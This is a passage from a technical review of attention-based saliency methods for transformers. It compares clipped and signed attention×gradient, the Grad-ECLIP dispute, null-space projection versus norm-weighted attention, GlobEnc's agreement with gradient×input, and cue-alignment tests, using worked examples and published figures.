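| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention from [CLS] × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Eggen and colleagues derive the fourth score from Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among players in a game. But they note that for a plain sum the Shapley values are proportional to the terms themselves, so the gain comes from the gradient, not the game theory. The gain also depends on reading only the [CLS] row. Grad-SAM also uses gradients but includes attention between all positions, and it did no better than raw [CLS] attention on two of the three datasets.

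GAE did worse than plain gradient×input in the first test by Ali and colleagues, with 0.821 against 0.847 on film-review sentences and 0.872 against 0.920 on full reviews. Multiplying by attention therefore does not guarantee a better score than the gradient alone.

### What clipping removes

Setting negative gradients to zero discards evidence against the class. In the three-token head, token 3 lowers the class score by 0.30 but gets a saliency score of zero, the same as a token with no effect. Clipping before averaging over heads also hides opposite effects in different heads. If a token adds 0.4 through one head and subtracts 0.4 through another, the average is 0.2 with clipping, instead of 0.

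Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, looked for the original reason for clipping and found little beyond a wish to highlight regions that favour the target class. They reran GAE on vision transformers with signed gradients and with absolute gradients. The maps from absolute gradients did not distinguish between classes. Signed gradients worked well on images of two animals, giving positive scores to one and negative scores to the other, but produced poor maps for images of a single object.

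They attribute the poor maps to the other 999 classes, which all depend on the same region when only one object is in view and affect the scores in no clear direction. Rollout may also contribute. Suppose [CLS] takes half its content from position j, j takes half from token k, and k has the value −1. The output is −0.25, and in each layer the weight times its gradient is also −0.25. Multiplying the layers gives k a score of about +0.06, so evidence against the class appears as evidence for it. This happens because the gradient in each layer already includes the sign of everything above, and rollout applies that sign twice.

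To test signed gradients, Cui and colleagues attached a picture of zebras to each of 5,000 ordinary photographs. When they masked the highest-scoring patches first, signed GAE and ordinary GAE did about equally well. When they masked the lowest-scoring patches first, the signed version was clearly better because it removed the zebras first, which improved recognition of the original object. This confirms that clipping loses negative evidence, but it doesn't show that signed scores rank the evidence *for* a class better. The maps also explain the combined picture, not the original photograph.

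A more convincing case is a photograph labelled "kite", the bird of prey, that a model classified as a bald eagle. Cui and colleagues mapped the difference between two class scores and found that the model treated the eagle's white head as a sign of a kite. They then checked the training images and found many bald eagles wrongly labelled as kites. These mislabelled photographs support the map without relying on any saliency method.

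### The dispute over Grad-ECLIP

CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, using a separate encoder for each. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider its softmax attention too sparse to explain a match, since a few patches receive nearly all the weight. For each patch, they multiply the value vector elementwise by the gradient at the attention output and sum the components. They then multiply this sum by a "loosened" weight instead of the softmax weight α_j. The loosened weight is the cosine between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

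*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) correctly proves that Grad-ECLIP's first step is the gradient with respect to the attention weight. This is the identity ∂y/∂α_j = w·v_j from the single-head derivation. Grad-ECLIP is therefore an attention×gradient method with a different attention weight, although the Grad-ECLIP paper presents it as an alternative to methods based on attention maps.

The loosened weight is hard to defend as a description of the model. If a head gives a patch a weight of 0.001, almost none of that patch reaches the output, however useful its content would have been. Cui and Fan also show that the loosened weight can reverse the order of two keys. With the query (1, 0), the key (1.414, 1.414) gets more attention than (0.8, 0.6) but has a smaller cosine with the query.

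Their strongest objection is that Grad-ECLIP merges a layer's heads into one before it computes anything. Merging the heads in the last layer of the image encoder reduced CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images from 55.90% to 2.22%, while merging them in the last layer of the text encoder reduced it only to 51.93%. Because the model with the merged image encoder layer classifies so few images correctly, we need separate evidence that its gradients describe the original model.

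Cui and Fan's experiments provide a little evidence. Deleting the top-ranked tenth of each image reduced recognition from 0.71 to 0.52, or to 0.49 when they left out the loosened weight. With captions, the loosened weight helped slightly. They report no results for a random order, so it's unclear how good these rankings are.

Cui and Fan also propose that an explanation should look worse when the model performs worse. This doesn't follow, because a map ranks patches against each other, and the right ones can rank highest even when the match score is low. Cui and Fan say they wrote the paper after reviewers of their other work kept asking for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP. That gives them a stake in the outcome, but it doesn't affect the proof or the accuracy figures.

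### Which output, and which derivative

All these methods measure importance as an effect on one chosen number, and the choice can change how words rank. Suppose one word adds 3 to the "positive" score and 2 to the "negative" score, while another adds 2 to the positive score and subtracts 1 from the negative. The first word has more effect on the positive score, but the second has more effect on the difference between the scores, which determines the label. Ali and colleagues used this difference to look for bias in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, and found that names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the classifier towards positive and "castro" towards negative.

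The methods also assume that a particular derivative captures that effect, whether at the real input or along a path from a baseline. The constant-weight score is the derivative of a different function, a network whose attention weights stay fixed when the input changes. The repaired gradient that agreed best with masking in BERT therefore leaves out every path through the queries and keys, so it doesn't meet Bastings and Filippova's aim of covering the whole computation.

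## Whether projection and norm weighting correct the same error

In pretrained BERT, projection and norm weighting both remove most of the attention on [SEP], but for different reasons. Small changes to the value vectors are enough to make their results differ.

### Three heads worked through

We calculated the scores in this table from the two definitions; they are not results from the papers. Each head attends to three tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the output projection leaves the value vectors unchanged.

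| Head | Value vectors | Attention weights | Effective attention | Norm-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel values | (0.1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.012, 0.234, 0.100 | 0.07, 0.40, 0.30 |
| Independent values | (0, 0, 0.1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.07, 0.40, 0.30 |
| Duplicate values | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |

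In the three-token head with parallel values from the single-head derivation, both corrections move token 1 from first place to last. Norm weighting does this because token 1's value vector is short. Projection does it because token 2's value vector points the same way and is twenty times as long, so an extra 0.035 of weight on token 2 could replace the whole 0.7 on token 1.

In the head with independent values, token 1's vector is just as short, so its norm-weighted score is still 0.07. But no other token can supply the third component of the output. The null space contains only the zero vector, so projection leaves token 1's weight at 0.7. If we shrink the vector's length from 0.1 to 0.001, the norm-weighted score falls to 0.0007, but the effective weight stays at 0.7. The effective weight drops from 0.7 to zero only when the vector is exactly zero.

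Computing a matrix's rank numerically requires a cutoff below which singular values count as zero. When Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the rank of the transformed values, their cutoff was about 0.00006 times the largest singular value for texts of up to 512 tokens. A vector of length 0.001 in this head would still be above that cutoff.

In the head with duplicate values, the weight of 0 stands for a negligible softmax weight. The head's output would be the same whichever of the two identical vectors it came from, so projection splits the 0.6 equally between the two tokens. Norm weighting assigns all of it to token 1, the token the output came from.

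Efficient attention, Naim and Asher's version of projection, is no closer to norm weighting. It leaves the weights unchanged in the heads with parallel and independent values, and splits the 0.6 equally in the head with duplicate values.

### Projection as a regression

All three results follow from writing effective attention with the pseudoinverse V⁺ of the value matrix:

a⊥ = a V V⁺

Here aV is the head's output, and V⁺ turns it back into the shortest weight vector that would produce it.

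Null-space projection is the same calculation as a linear regression without an intercept. The tokens are the data points, the attention weight is the quantity to predict, and the components of the value vectors are the predictors. Effective attention is the fitted value for each token, and the null-space part is the residual. Naim and Asher's column of ones adds the intercept.

The matrix M = VV⁺ has one row and one column per token, and

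a⊥_j = Σ_k M_jk α_k

The diagonal entry M_jj, called the leverage of token j in statistics, is the share of its own attention weight that the token keeps after projection, between 0 and 1. The other entries in the row determine how much the other tokens' weights contribute. If the value vectors are linearly independent, every leverage is 1 and projection leaves the attention weights unchanged. Two tokens with identical value vectors each have a leverage of 0.5, so each keeps half of its own weight and receives half of the other's.

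With parallel values, token 1 has a leverage of only 0.0025, so its attention weight of 0.7 contributes just 0.0017 to its effective weight. The attention weight on token 2 contributes another 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, about 85% of the total. Token 1 would therefore have an effective weight of 0.01 even if its own attention weight were zero. A norm-weighted score includes no contribution from other tokens, because it depends only on the token's own weight and vector.

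Leverage also explains when the two corrections agree about [SEP]. The leverages in a text add up to the rank of V, so with 64-component values they average 0.5 for 128 tokens and 0.125 for 512. If the other tokens' values already span the whole value space, then

M_jj = q / (1 + q)

where q is proportional to the square of the length of v_j. A token with a leverage of 0.5 has q = 1. If we shrink its vector to a fifth of its length, q becomes 0.04 and the leverage about 0.04. Norm weighting would divide the token's score by five, but its leverage falls by a factor of 13. In a long text, projection can therefore discount a short vector like [SEP]'s even more heavily than norm weighting does.

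In a short text this discount disappears. In one head of their film-review encoder, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the rank equalled the number of tokens up to 64, then stayed at 64. Up to that length every token's leverage is 1, so projection removes none of the attention on [SEP], however short its vector is.

Even in long texts, projection only measures length relative to the other tokens' vectors. In the head with parallel values, multiplying the second component of every value by 100 doesn't change effective attention, because rescaling a predictor doesn't change a regression's fitted values. But it raises token 3's norm-weighted score from 0.30 to 30.

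### Published comparisons

In an appendix, Kobayashi and colleagues compared both corrections with raw attention on texts of different lengths. They didn't correlate the corrections with each other, but their plot shows that the two disagree on short texts. Effective attention was identical to raw attention for those texts, while norm-weighted attention differed from raw attention at every length.

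The other published contrast concerns [CLS]. Sun and Marasović found that projection reduced the attention on [SEP] but not on [CLS], and noted that Kobayashi and colleagues had found small contributions from both. To check that this result didn't depend on reading only the weights from [CLS] to itself, they also plotted the attention that other tokens give to [CLS] in every layer, and projection made no visible difference there either.

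This contrast is weak evidence about the methods, because the models and texts differ too. Sun and Marasović used fine-tuned BERT on mostly short texts, possibly with padding, while Kobayashi and colleagues used pretrained BERT on longer ones. The plots of attention to [CLS] also scale colours to the range of the weights, which differs between raw and effective attention, so the same shade can represent different weights. The [SEP] plots use the same scaling but did change from raw to effective attention, which suggests that the two markers behave differently in the fine-tuned models.

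A closer comparison comes from Brunner and colleagues, who ran the projection on pretrained BERT with the same collection of Wikipedia passages. After projection, full stops and commas generally received more attention than either [CLS] or [SEP]. Both corrections therefore seem to give [CLS] little weight when the model and data are the same, and the disagreement probably comes from fine-tuning, text length or padding. The corrections are more likely to differ on punctuation, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that full stops and commas also contribute little. But one study plots weights and the other vector lengths, so we can't compare their values directly.

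In 2021, Sun and Marasović suggested a more formal study of the two corrections, but nobody seems to have published one. Naim and Asher compare their version of the projection with the original, but not with norm weighting. A useful test would be to run both corrections on the same texts, with padding removed, and report their correlation separately for texts above and below 64 tokens.

### Attention×gradient after projection

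If we replace the raw weights in the attention×gradient scores, α_j g_j, with effective ones, the total over all tokens stays the same:

Σ_j a⊥_j g_j = a⊥Vw = aVw = Σ_j α_j g_j

This holds for any readout w, because both sets of weights produce the same head output. The individual scores can still change. With the readout (1, −1), the head with parallel values gives:

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total |
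|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight × gradient | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Effective weight × gradient | 0.001 | 0.469 | −0.300 | 0.17 |

Projection has shifted nearly all of token 1's contribution onto token 2. But setting token 1's value to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed lowers the class score by 0.07, not 0.001.

Projection can also reverse the sign of a token's product of weight and gradient. Suppose two tokens have the one-component values 1 and −1 and the attention weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the class score is the head's output, 0.2. The gradients with respect to the weights are 1 and −1, so the raw products are 0.6 and −0.4. Projection gives effective weights of 0.1 and −0.1, so both products become 0.1. The second token lowers the class score by 0.4, but after projection it appears to raise the score because its effective weight and gradient are both negative.

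If a method discards negative products before summing, the total can also differ between raw and effective weights. In the two-token head, the positive products sum to 0.6 with raw weights and 0.2 with effective ones. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) introduced a score that keeps only positive products, but it multiplies the gradient by relevance instead of the attention weight. *GRAF-VLA* (2026), which explains models that control robots from images and instructions, clips the product of raw attention and its gradient.

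*GRAF-VLA* also uses the clipped products to set how much each head counts. It divides their sum by the sum of the head's positive gradients, then applies a softmax to these ratios across heads. For the two-token head, the ratio would be 0.6 with raw weights and 0.2 with effective ones. Projecting the weights first would therefore change how much each head counts as well as the ranking of tokens within it, even though every head's output would stay the same.

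### What happens when a value vector changes

The gradient at a token contains the raw attention weight, not the effective one. For a head with a linear readout,

∂y/∂v_j = α_j w

The gradient formula that Lopardo and colleagues proved for their one-layer classifier also has the softmax weight in both its value term and its key term. Projection finds other weights that give the same output for the current values, but it doesn't affect how the network responds when those values change.

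To see the difference, add (1, 0) to token 1's value in the head with parallel values and hold the attention weights fixed. The output changes by (0.7, 0). With the effective weights held fixed instead, it would change by only (0.012, 0). The missing 0.688 is the null-space part of token 1's weight, which had no net effect on the output until the value changed. If n is the null-space part and ΔV is the change in the values, then

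n(V + ΔV) = nV + nΔV = nΔV

which is usually not zero.

The head with duplicate values shows the opposite error. Token 2 has an attention weight of zero, so changing its value does not change the output. But its effective weight of 0.3 implies that the output would change by 0.3 times the edit.

Editing a real word would usually change its key too, and therefore the attention weights. That doesn't justify the projection, because the key and query paths of the gradient also contain the raw weights. The score gradients of a softmax must sum to zero, and α_j(g_j − y) does so with raw weights. With effective weights in the same formula, the sum is about 0.11 in the head with parallel values.

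Pascual and colleagues found that gradients within a head closely followed raw attention. Their texts had at most 64 tokens, a length at which raw and effective weights are normally identical, so the experiments can't show which of the two the gradients follow. In longer texts, where the two differ, the gradient through the value path should still follow the raw weights.

There is indirect evidence that raw weights help predict the effect of an edit. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason step by step about images. They blocked a model's attention to parts of an image and measured how much less likely its original text became. They then trained a linear formula, with one learned coefficient per head, to predict this effect from the raw attention on each part.

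On one 8-billion-parameter model, the formula scored 0.72 on a measure of how well predicted effects match actual ones. AttnLRP, which needs a backward pass, scored 0.71, the plain average of the attention weights 0.40, and random scores 0.31. A coefficient per head can correct for heads that matter little overall, but not for a single token with a short value vector. Kang and colleagues didn't test projected weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the useful information lay in the null space.

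### What "does not affect the output" means

Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as "the part of the attention weights that actually affects the model output". This is correct if we remove the null-space part as a whole and keep the values fixed, but it doesn't follow that each token's share of the null-space part is irrelevant.

In the head with parallel values, the null-space part is (0.688, −0.034, 0). Subtracting all of it leaves the output unchanged because token 1's contribution falls by 0.069 and token 2's rises by 0.069. Subtracting only the 0.688 from token 1 does change the output. The null-space part is a joint change to both tokens' weights, so we can't simply deduct one entry of it from one token's saliency score.

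A defender of projection could reply that norm-weighted scores aren't unique. For the values 1, 2 and 3, for example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same output as 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but the norm-weighted scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 for the first set and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 for the second. Later layers receive the same vector either way, so the difference between these scores can't affect them. Norm weighting therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that projection was designed to remove.

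This is a good argument if the aim is only to describe what can be inferred about the weights from the output vector. But a saliency score is meant to measure which tokens the output depended on, and changing a token's value affects the output differently under the two sets of weights. Which set the network used is therefore part of how its output depends on the text.

Removing the ambiguity also requires choosing a rule that the network doesn't determine. The pseudoinverse gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares. If we minimise the sum of absolute weights instead, the head with parallel values gets 0, 0.235 and 0.1, so token 1 has no effective weight. For the head with duplicate values, this rule doesn't give a unique answer, because every split of the 0.6 into two non-negative parts has the same sum.

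Effective attention is a minimal-size solution, because being perpendicular to the null space gives it the smallest sum of squares. Yet Brunner and colleagues said it was unclear how to interpret such a solution when the weights must sum to one.

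## Whether corrected attention agrees better with gradients

If gradients cover more of the path from word to label than attention does, a good correction should bring attention rankings closer to gradient rankings. Modarressi and colleagues tested this most directly when they introduced GlobEnc. Agreement improved a great deal, but the result depends on which gradient score is used as the reference. Nobody seems to have run the same test on null-space projection.

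### The GlobEnc comparison

They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: sentiment in film-review sentences (SST-2), inference between two sentences (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). For every validation text, they built several kinds of token-to-token map for each layer, combined the layers with rollout, and read off the scores from [CLS]. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the length of gradient×input for the true class, ‖g_i ⊙ x_i‖. The averages were:

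| Map used in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, fixed half for the residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, fixed half for the residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual, first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
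| GlobEnc: norms, residual, both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The third row keeps the raw weights but gives each position the residual share that GlobEnc measured for it, which helps separate the two main corrections. On SST-2, replacing weights with norms adds 0.55 without a residual and 0.54 with one. Including a realistic residual adds 0.30 with weights and 0.29 with norms. MNLI gives similar figures. On HateXplain, the residual matters more, adding 0.41 with weights, and norms add only 0.13 with the residual included. The separation is imperfect because the measured shares depend on vector lengths.

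The pattern also holds in BERT-large and in ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to detect replaced words. GlobEnc's correlations range from 0.76 to 0.83 in BERT-large and from 0.47 to 0.68 in ELECTRA. GlobEnc outperforms norms with the residual by a small margin, between 0.03 and 0.14, in all nine combinations of model and task.

### What rollout adds

Modarressi and colleagues also scored the SST-2 sentences with the last layer's map alone:

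| Map | Last layer only | Rollout over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Norms, actual residual | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| GlobEnc | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Rollout helps much more when the maps include the residual, because across layers the residual affects every token. It determines how much of each word stays at its own position until [CLS] attends there. Within a single layer, the residual changes only the score of [CLS] itself in the [CLS] row.

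GlobEnc's correlation is −0.47 after the first layer, 0.74 after the sixth and 0.77 after the twelfth. Modarressi and colleagues infer that BERT identifies the decisive tokens within the first few layers and that later layers only slightly change their ranking. They add that the predicted class may still change after the ranking settles.

### Why one normalisation makes agreement worse

Adding the first normalisation lowers the SST-2 correlation from 0.73 to −0.21. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the drop to the learned scales of the two normalisations, which oppose each other and partly cancel when a method includes both. As evidence, they report a strong negative correlation between the two sets of scales, measured on components at least three standard deviations from the mean.

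A small example shows how counting only the first could reorder tokens. Suppose two tokens contribute the parts (1, 3) and (2, 1), with lengths of 3.2 and 2.2. If the first normalisation multiplies the first component by 3, the lengths become 4.2 and 6.1, and the order reverses. If the second normalisation then multiplies that component by 0.3, the lengths become 3.1 and 2.1, and the original order returns. (The example leaves out the subtraction of means and the division by standard deviations.)

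Rollout alone doesn't cause the problem. On 256 SST-2 sentences, Modarressi and colleagues compared each layer's map with Hidden Token Attribution, computed by multiplying the derivatives by the layer's input vectors. The map with only the first normalisation again agreed much less than the other two. However, these single-layer correlations may overstate the agreement for all the maps. Each map has large entries on its diagonal, where the residual is counted, so any two maps will correlate to some extent even if they distribute the remaining attention differently.

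The researchers call their explanation speculation. One could test it directly by computing the lengths without the extreme components and seeing whether the correlation recovers.

### Earlier results for rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema had compared attention with gradients two years earlier, but they corrected only for the layers below and for a fixed residual connection. Their main model was a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. On 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with input gradients was 0.46 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for attention flow. On DistilBERT fine-tuned for SST-2, the figures were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

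GlobEnc reports −0.24 for rollout on the same sentiment task. Modarressi and colleagues note that Abnar and Zuidema used DistilBERT instead of BERT and summed the gradients without multiplying by the input. Because of these differences, subtracting one study's numbers from the other's wouldn't show how much GlobEnc improved on rollout. It is safer to compare the two methods within GlobEnc's own table.

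Ferrando and colleagues don't report how well ALTI correlates with gradients. They test it against gradient methods by removing tokens. ALTI did better than gradient×input in those tests, so a higher correlation with gradient×input wouldn't necessarily have made ALTI a better score.

### How much the special tokens matter

Abnar and Zuidema's first-layer results also show how much a single token can affect these correlations. In that layer, rollout halves every weight in the [CLS] row and adds 0.5 to the score of [CLS], so the order of the other tokens doesn't change. Yet the average correlation was 0.53 for raw attention and 0.22 for rollout. The ranking must therefore have included [CLS], and moving that one token lowered the average correlation by 0.31.

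More generally, suppose a correction moves k of a text's n tokens from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and the reference also puts them at the bottom. The rank correlation then rises by

6k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

whatever the order of the other tokens. With 25 tokens and k = 3, the rise is 0.63. Moving [CLS], [SEP] and the full stop could thus produce a gain as large as the 0.55 that norms add on SST-2, without improving the order of the words at all.

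This is an upper limit, and we don't know where gradient×input ranks these tokens. But GlobEnc's comparison also seems to rank [CLS] with the words, since adding the residual slightly changes even the first-layer correlation. Modarressi and colleagues give no separate figures for words, which are usually what readers of a saliency map care about.

### The missing test for projection

No published study seems to have measured the correlation between effective attention and a gradient score. Sun and Marasović compared effective attention with raw attention, as did Brunner and colleagues. Abnar and Zuidema suggested building their graph from effective weights but didn't try it. Modarressi and colleagues left projection out of their comparison, noting that it takes a lot of computation and doesn't account for the rest of the encoder layer.

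Null-space projection can't change the attention weights of a text with at most 64 tokens and linearly independent value vectors. SST-2 sentences are normally that short, so with padding removed, effective attention should score −0.11 for agreement with gradients, the same as raw attention.

For the same reason, the correlations that Pascual and colleagues measured for raw attention hold equally for effective attention. Whether projection helps on longer texts is an open question.

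### Which gradient score to use

The three-token head with parallel values, from the single-head derivation, shows that a correction can agree better with one gradient score and worse with another. We can compare the attention scores with the gradient norm and with the length of gradient×input in that head:

| Score | Rank correlation with gradient norm | Rank correlation with gradient×input length |
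|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1 | −1 |
| Effective attention | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Norm-weighted attention | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient×input and norm weighting both include the length of the token's own vector, so GlobEnc's choice of reference favours the norm-based maps. That choice is reasonable if the aim is to measure contribution, but the table doesn't show whether norm-based maps would also agree better with sensitivity.

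The gradient norm is also not obviously the worse reference. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested saliency methods on classifiers that had learned planted shortcuts, such as a single word that reveals the label. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, they knew which tokens should rank highest. For BERT, the gradient norm reached a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Its precision was much lower for a recurrent model. A planted shortcut is an unusually clear cue, so this test is weak evidence of how well the norm ranks the other words in an ordinary review.

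In transformers, more elaborate gradient methods often disagree with one another. Neely and colleagues compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, which passes back the difference between each unit's activation on the real input and on a baseline. On SST-2, Kendall's τ between the two was 0.87 for a BiLSTM but only 0.05 for DistilBERT. The τ between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, was 0.97 for the BiLSTM and 0.50 for DistilBERT.

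No attention score can agree closely with all of the references when they differ this much. If two reference rankings of a text's tokens are uncorrelated, a score that has a rank correlation of 0.77 with one can reach at most 0.64 with the other.

### Agreement without a class

GlobEnc gives the same ranking whichever class we want to explain. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that rollout and ALTI also typically don't relate to a specific prediction. Such a score can still have a correlation of 0.77 with the gradient of one class.

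The likely reason is that taking the length of gradient×input discards the sign. If a two-class model's scores are exact opposites, whatever raises "positive" lowers "negative" by the same amount. The two gradients then have opposite signs but equal lengths, so both classes produce the same ranking. *Signed* gradient×input would reverse the ranking from one class to the other, and no class-independent score could match both.

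*Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests whether a method distinguishes between classes by ranking a text's tokens for two different classes and computing τ between the rankings. A high τ means the method barely distinguishes them. Attention gradients and attention×gradient both passed, averaging below 0.05. Raw attention and rollout can't pass, because neither uses the class. GlobEnc's high correlations are therefore evidence about how strongly tokens matter, but not about which class they support.

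### Whether embedding length produces the match

Gradient×input and the first layer's residual connection both include the token's embedding, so an embedding with a large norm could raise both scores and make them agree even if they had nothing else in common. No published study seems to test this, so what follows is our inference from the formulas.

The concern is valid for norms with the actual residual, because that method multiplies unnormalised lengths across layers. A token whose embedding is 20% longer gets a first-layer entry for its own position that is about 20% larger. The version that fixes the residual's share at one half doesn't have this length factor, and its SST-2 correlation is 0.48, compared with 0.73 for the version with the actual residual. Some of that gap could come from embedding length rather than a better estimate of the residual's share.

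The effect is probably small, though. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the lengths of the vectors entering BERT's layers vary by about 12% of their mean. If everything else in the two scores were independent and varied by 50%, a shared factor of that size would produce a correlation of about 0.05. It would produce a correlation of 0.73 by itself only if the other factors varied by about 7%.

Embedding length is an even less likely explanation for GlobEnc's 0.77, because normalisation removes most of the difference in length between positions. If two embeddings have lengths 10 and 12, and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 2 to each, the parts that the two positions keep differ by 20% before normalisation. Dividing each part by the length of its full vector gives 0.981 and 0.986, a difference of about 0.6%. GlobEnc divides this way twice and still has the highest agreement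 in the table.

BERT also normalises its embeddings before the first layer. If a program computes gradient×input before this step, doubling an embedding halves its gradient, so the length cancels there too. The two scores could still agree partly because of the embedding's direction, for example if the same few large components dominate both. Repeating GlobEnc's comparison with the plain gradient norm would remove the embedding from the reference and show how much of the match depends on it.

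### What agreement can show

Neely and colleagues object to evaluating methods by their agreement. Doing so means assuming that an ideal ranking of the words exists and that better methods correlate more highly with it. But a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, and several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, for instance, it isn't clear which word should rank higher. And if low agreement did prove a method wrong, at most one of the methods they tested on DistilBERT could be close to right.

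In GlobEnc's appendix, rollout of the raw weights for BERT-large on MNLI has a correlation of −0.61 with gradient×input, and norms alone have 0.13. Reversing the raw ranking, so that the least attended tokens come first, would give a correlation of 0.61. Few people would accept this reversed ranking as an explanation of BERT, even though it agrees with gradient×input much better than norm weighting does.

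Two saliency scores can also agree because they are algebraically related. *Reading Why* (2026) studies a transformer with a different attention rule and computes each word's evidence by integrating gradients along a path, with the attention denominators held fixed. This score had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with gradient×input under the same restriction. According to the paper, the two agree because the output grows roughly as a fixed power of the input's scale along the path, and for such a function the integral equals gradient×input divided by a constant. The near-perfect match means that integration hardly changes the ranking, so it isn't independent confirmation that the ranking is right.

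Sarpong and Commey take a more moderate position than Neely and colleagues. They argue that a disagreement between methods is informative only if the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline, path and kind of perturbation. Otherwise they measure different things, and we should expect them to differ. GlobEnc and gradient×input do not meet this condition, because only gradient×input involves a class score, so a correlation below 1 does not prove that GlobEnc is wrong. The drop to −0.21 is more informative, because the maps before and after it in the table differ by one component and are compared with the same reference.

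The GlobEnc study is most useful for showing which omissions make an attention-based score agree least with gradient×input. It doesn't establish that 0.77 is close to the truth.

### Stability and newer comparisons

Modarressi and colleagues average over texts but not over training runs, so their table doesn't show how much a correlation would change if they fine-tuned BERT again. Other results suggest that token rankings can change considerably between training runs. Ferrando and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their initial random weights and found that gradient methods ranked the same sentence's tokens less consistently across models than ALTI did.

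*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of DistilBERT by adding small random changes to its attention parameters. Rankings by average attention received had a mean rank correlation of only 0.64 between variants. The test used ten sentences, and the random changes only imitate retraining. Because the test compares different models, 0.64 doesn't limit how well two scores can agree within one model.

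*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* first measures how consistent rollout and a gradient explainer each are across training runs, then compares the two methods' rankings of 72 input variables at several network depths. GlobEnc's comparison would be easier to interpret if it also measured each method's consistency across training runs.

Eggen and colleagues compared attention with Shapley interaction values, which measure how much pairs of tokens jointly contribute to the output and don't involve gradients. In a few sentences, raw weights had weak and inconsistent correlations with these values. The gradients with respect to the attention weights correlated more strongly, in more layers and heads. This preliminary analysis used selected examples and didn't include norms or projected weights. Like GlobEnc's results, though, it suggests that the raw weight is the part of the calculation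 that agrees least with other measures of importance.

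## Whether corrected attention predicts the effect of removing a token

Removing a token and rerunning the model gives a reference that doesn't depend on gradients. Some researchers remove one token at a time and check whether the effects match the scores. Others remove the highest-scoring tokens together and measure how far the prediction falls. The scores that do best on one test don't always do best on the other, and the results depend heavily on how researchers remove the tokens.

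### Sentences with one decisive word

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests Value Zeroing on sentences where we know which word should matter. They come from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one word, so that one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT has to choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures", which the paper calls the cue, determines which is correct. The test set has 2,138 sentences, and fine-tuning on similar sentences raised BERT-base's accuracy from 96% to 99%.

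The cue alignment test measures what share of the [MASK] position's total score goes to the cue in each layer. Among the context-mixing scores, Value Zeroing gave the cue the largest share across the layers. Norm weighting clearly improved on raw attention, which did worse than random scores. With the residual connection and the first normalisation added to the norms, BERT seemed to barely use the cue.

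That last result follows partly from the measure. According to Kobayashi and colleagues' figures, a score that counts the residual leaves at most about 30% for the cue and all the other words combined in the middle and deep layers. Value Zeroing leaves the residual out, so it can give the cue a larger share. A second version of the test uses the cue's rank instead of its share, but it has a similar problem. If [MASK] itself ranks first, a single cue can rank second at best, which limits its average precision to 0.5 instead of 1.

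The second test compares cue alignment with probing. For each layer, Mohebbi and colleagues trained a small classifier to read "singular" or "plural" from the [MASK] vector and measured how well it did. They then correlated this performance with cue alignment across the layers:

| Score | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.52 | 0.56 |
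| Norms, residual, first normalisation | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Gradient×input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

BERT-base has only 12 layers, so the correlation across layers between two unrelated quantities would fall beyond ±0.59 about one time in twenty. Value Zeroing's lead over norm weighting is too small to mean much with so few layers.

The paper concludes from the negative correlations for gradients that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers. But the correlations may be negative because gradients at a layer measure what the output still depends on at that point, not what the layer mixes in. Once the [MASK] vector contains the grammatical number of "pictures", the answer no longer depends much on the vector at the position of "pictures". The gradient there should therefore fall in later layers, while the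 probe keeps improving.

### Blanking out one token at a time

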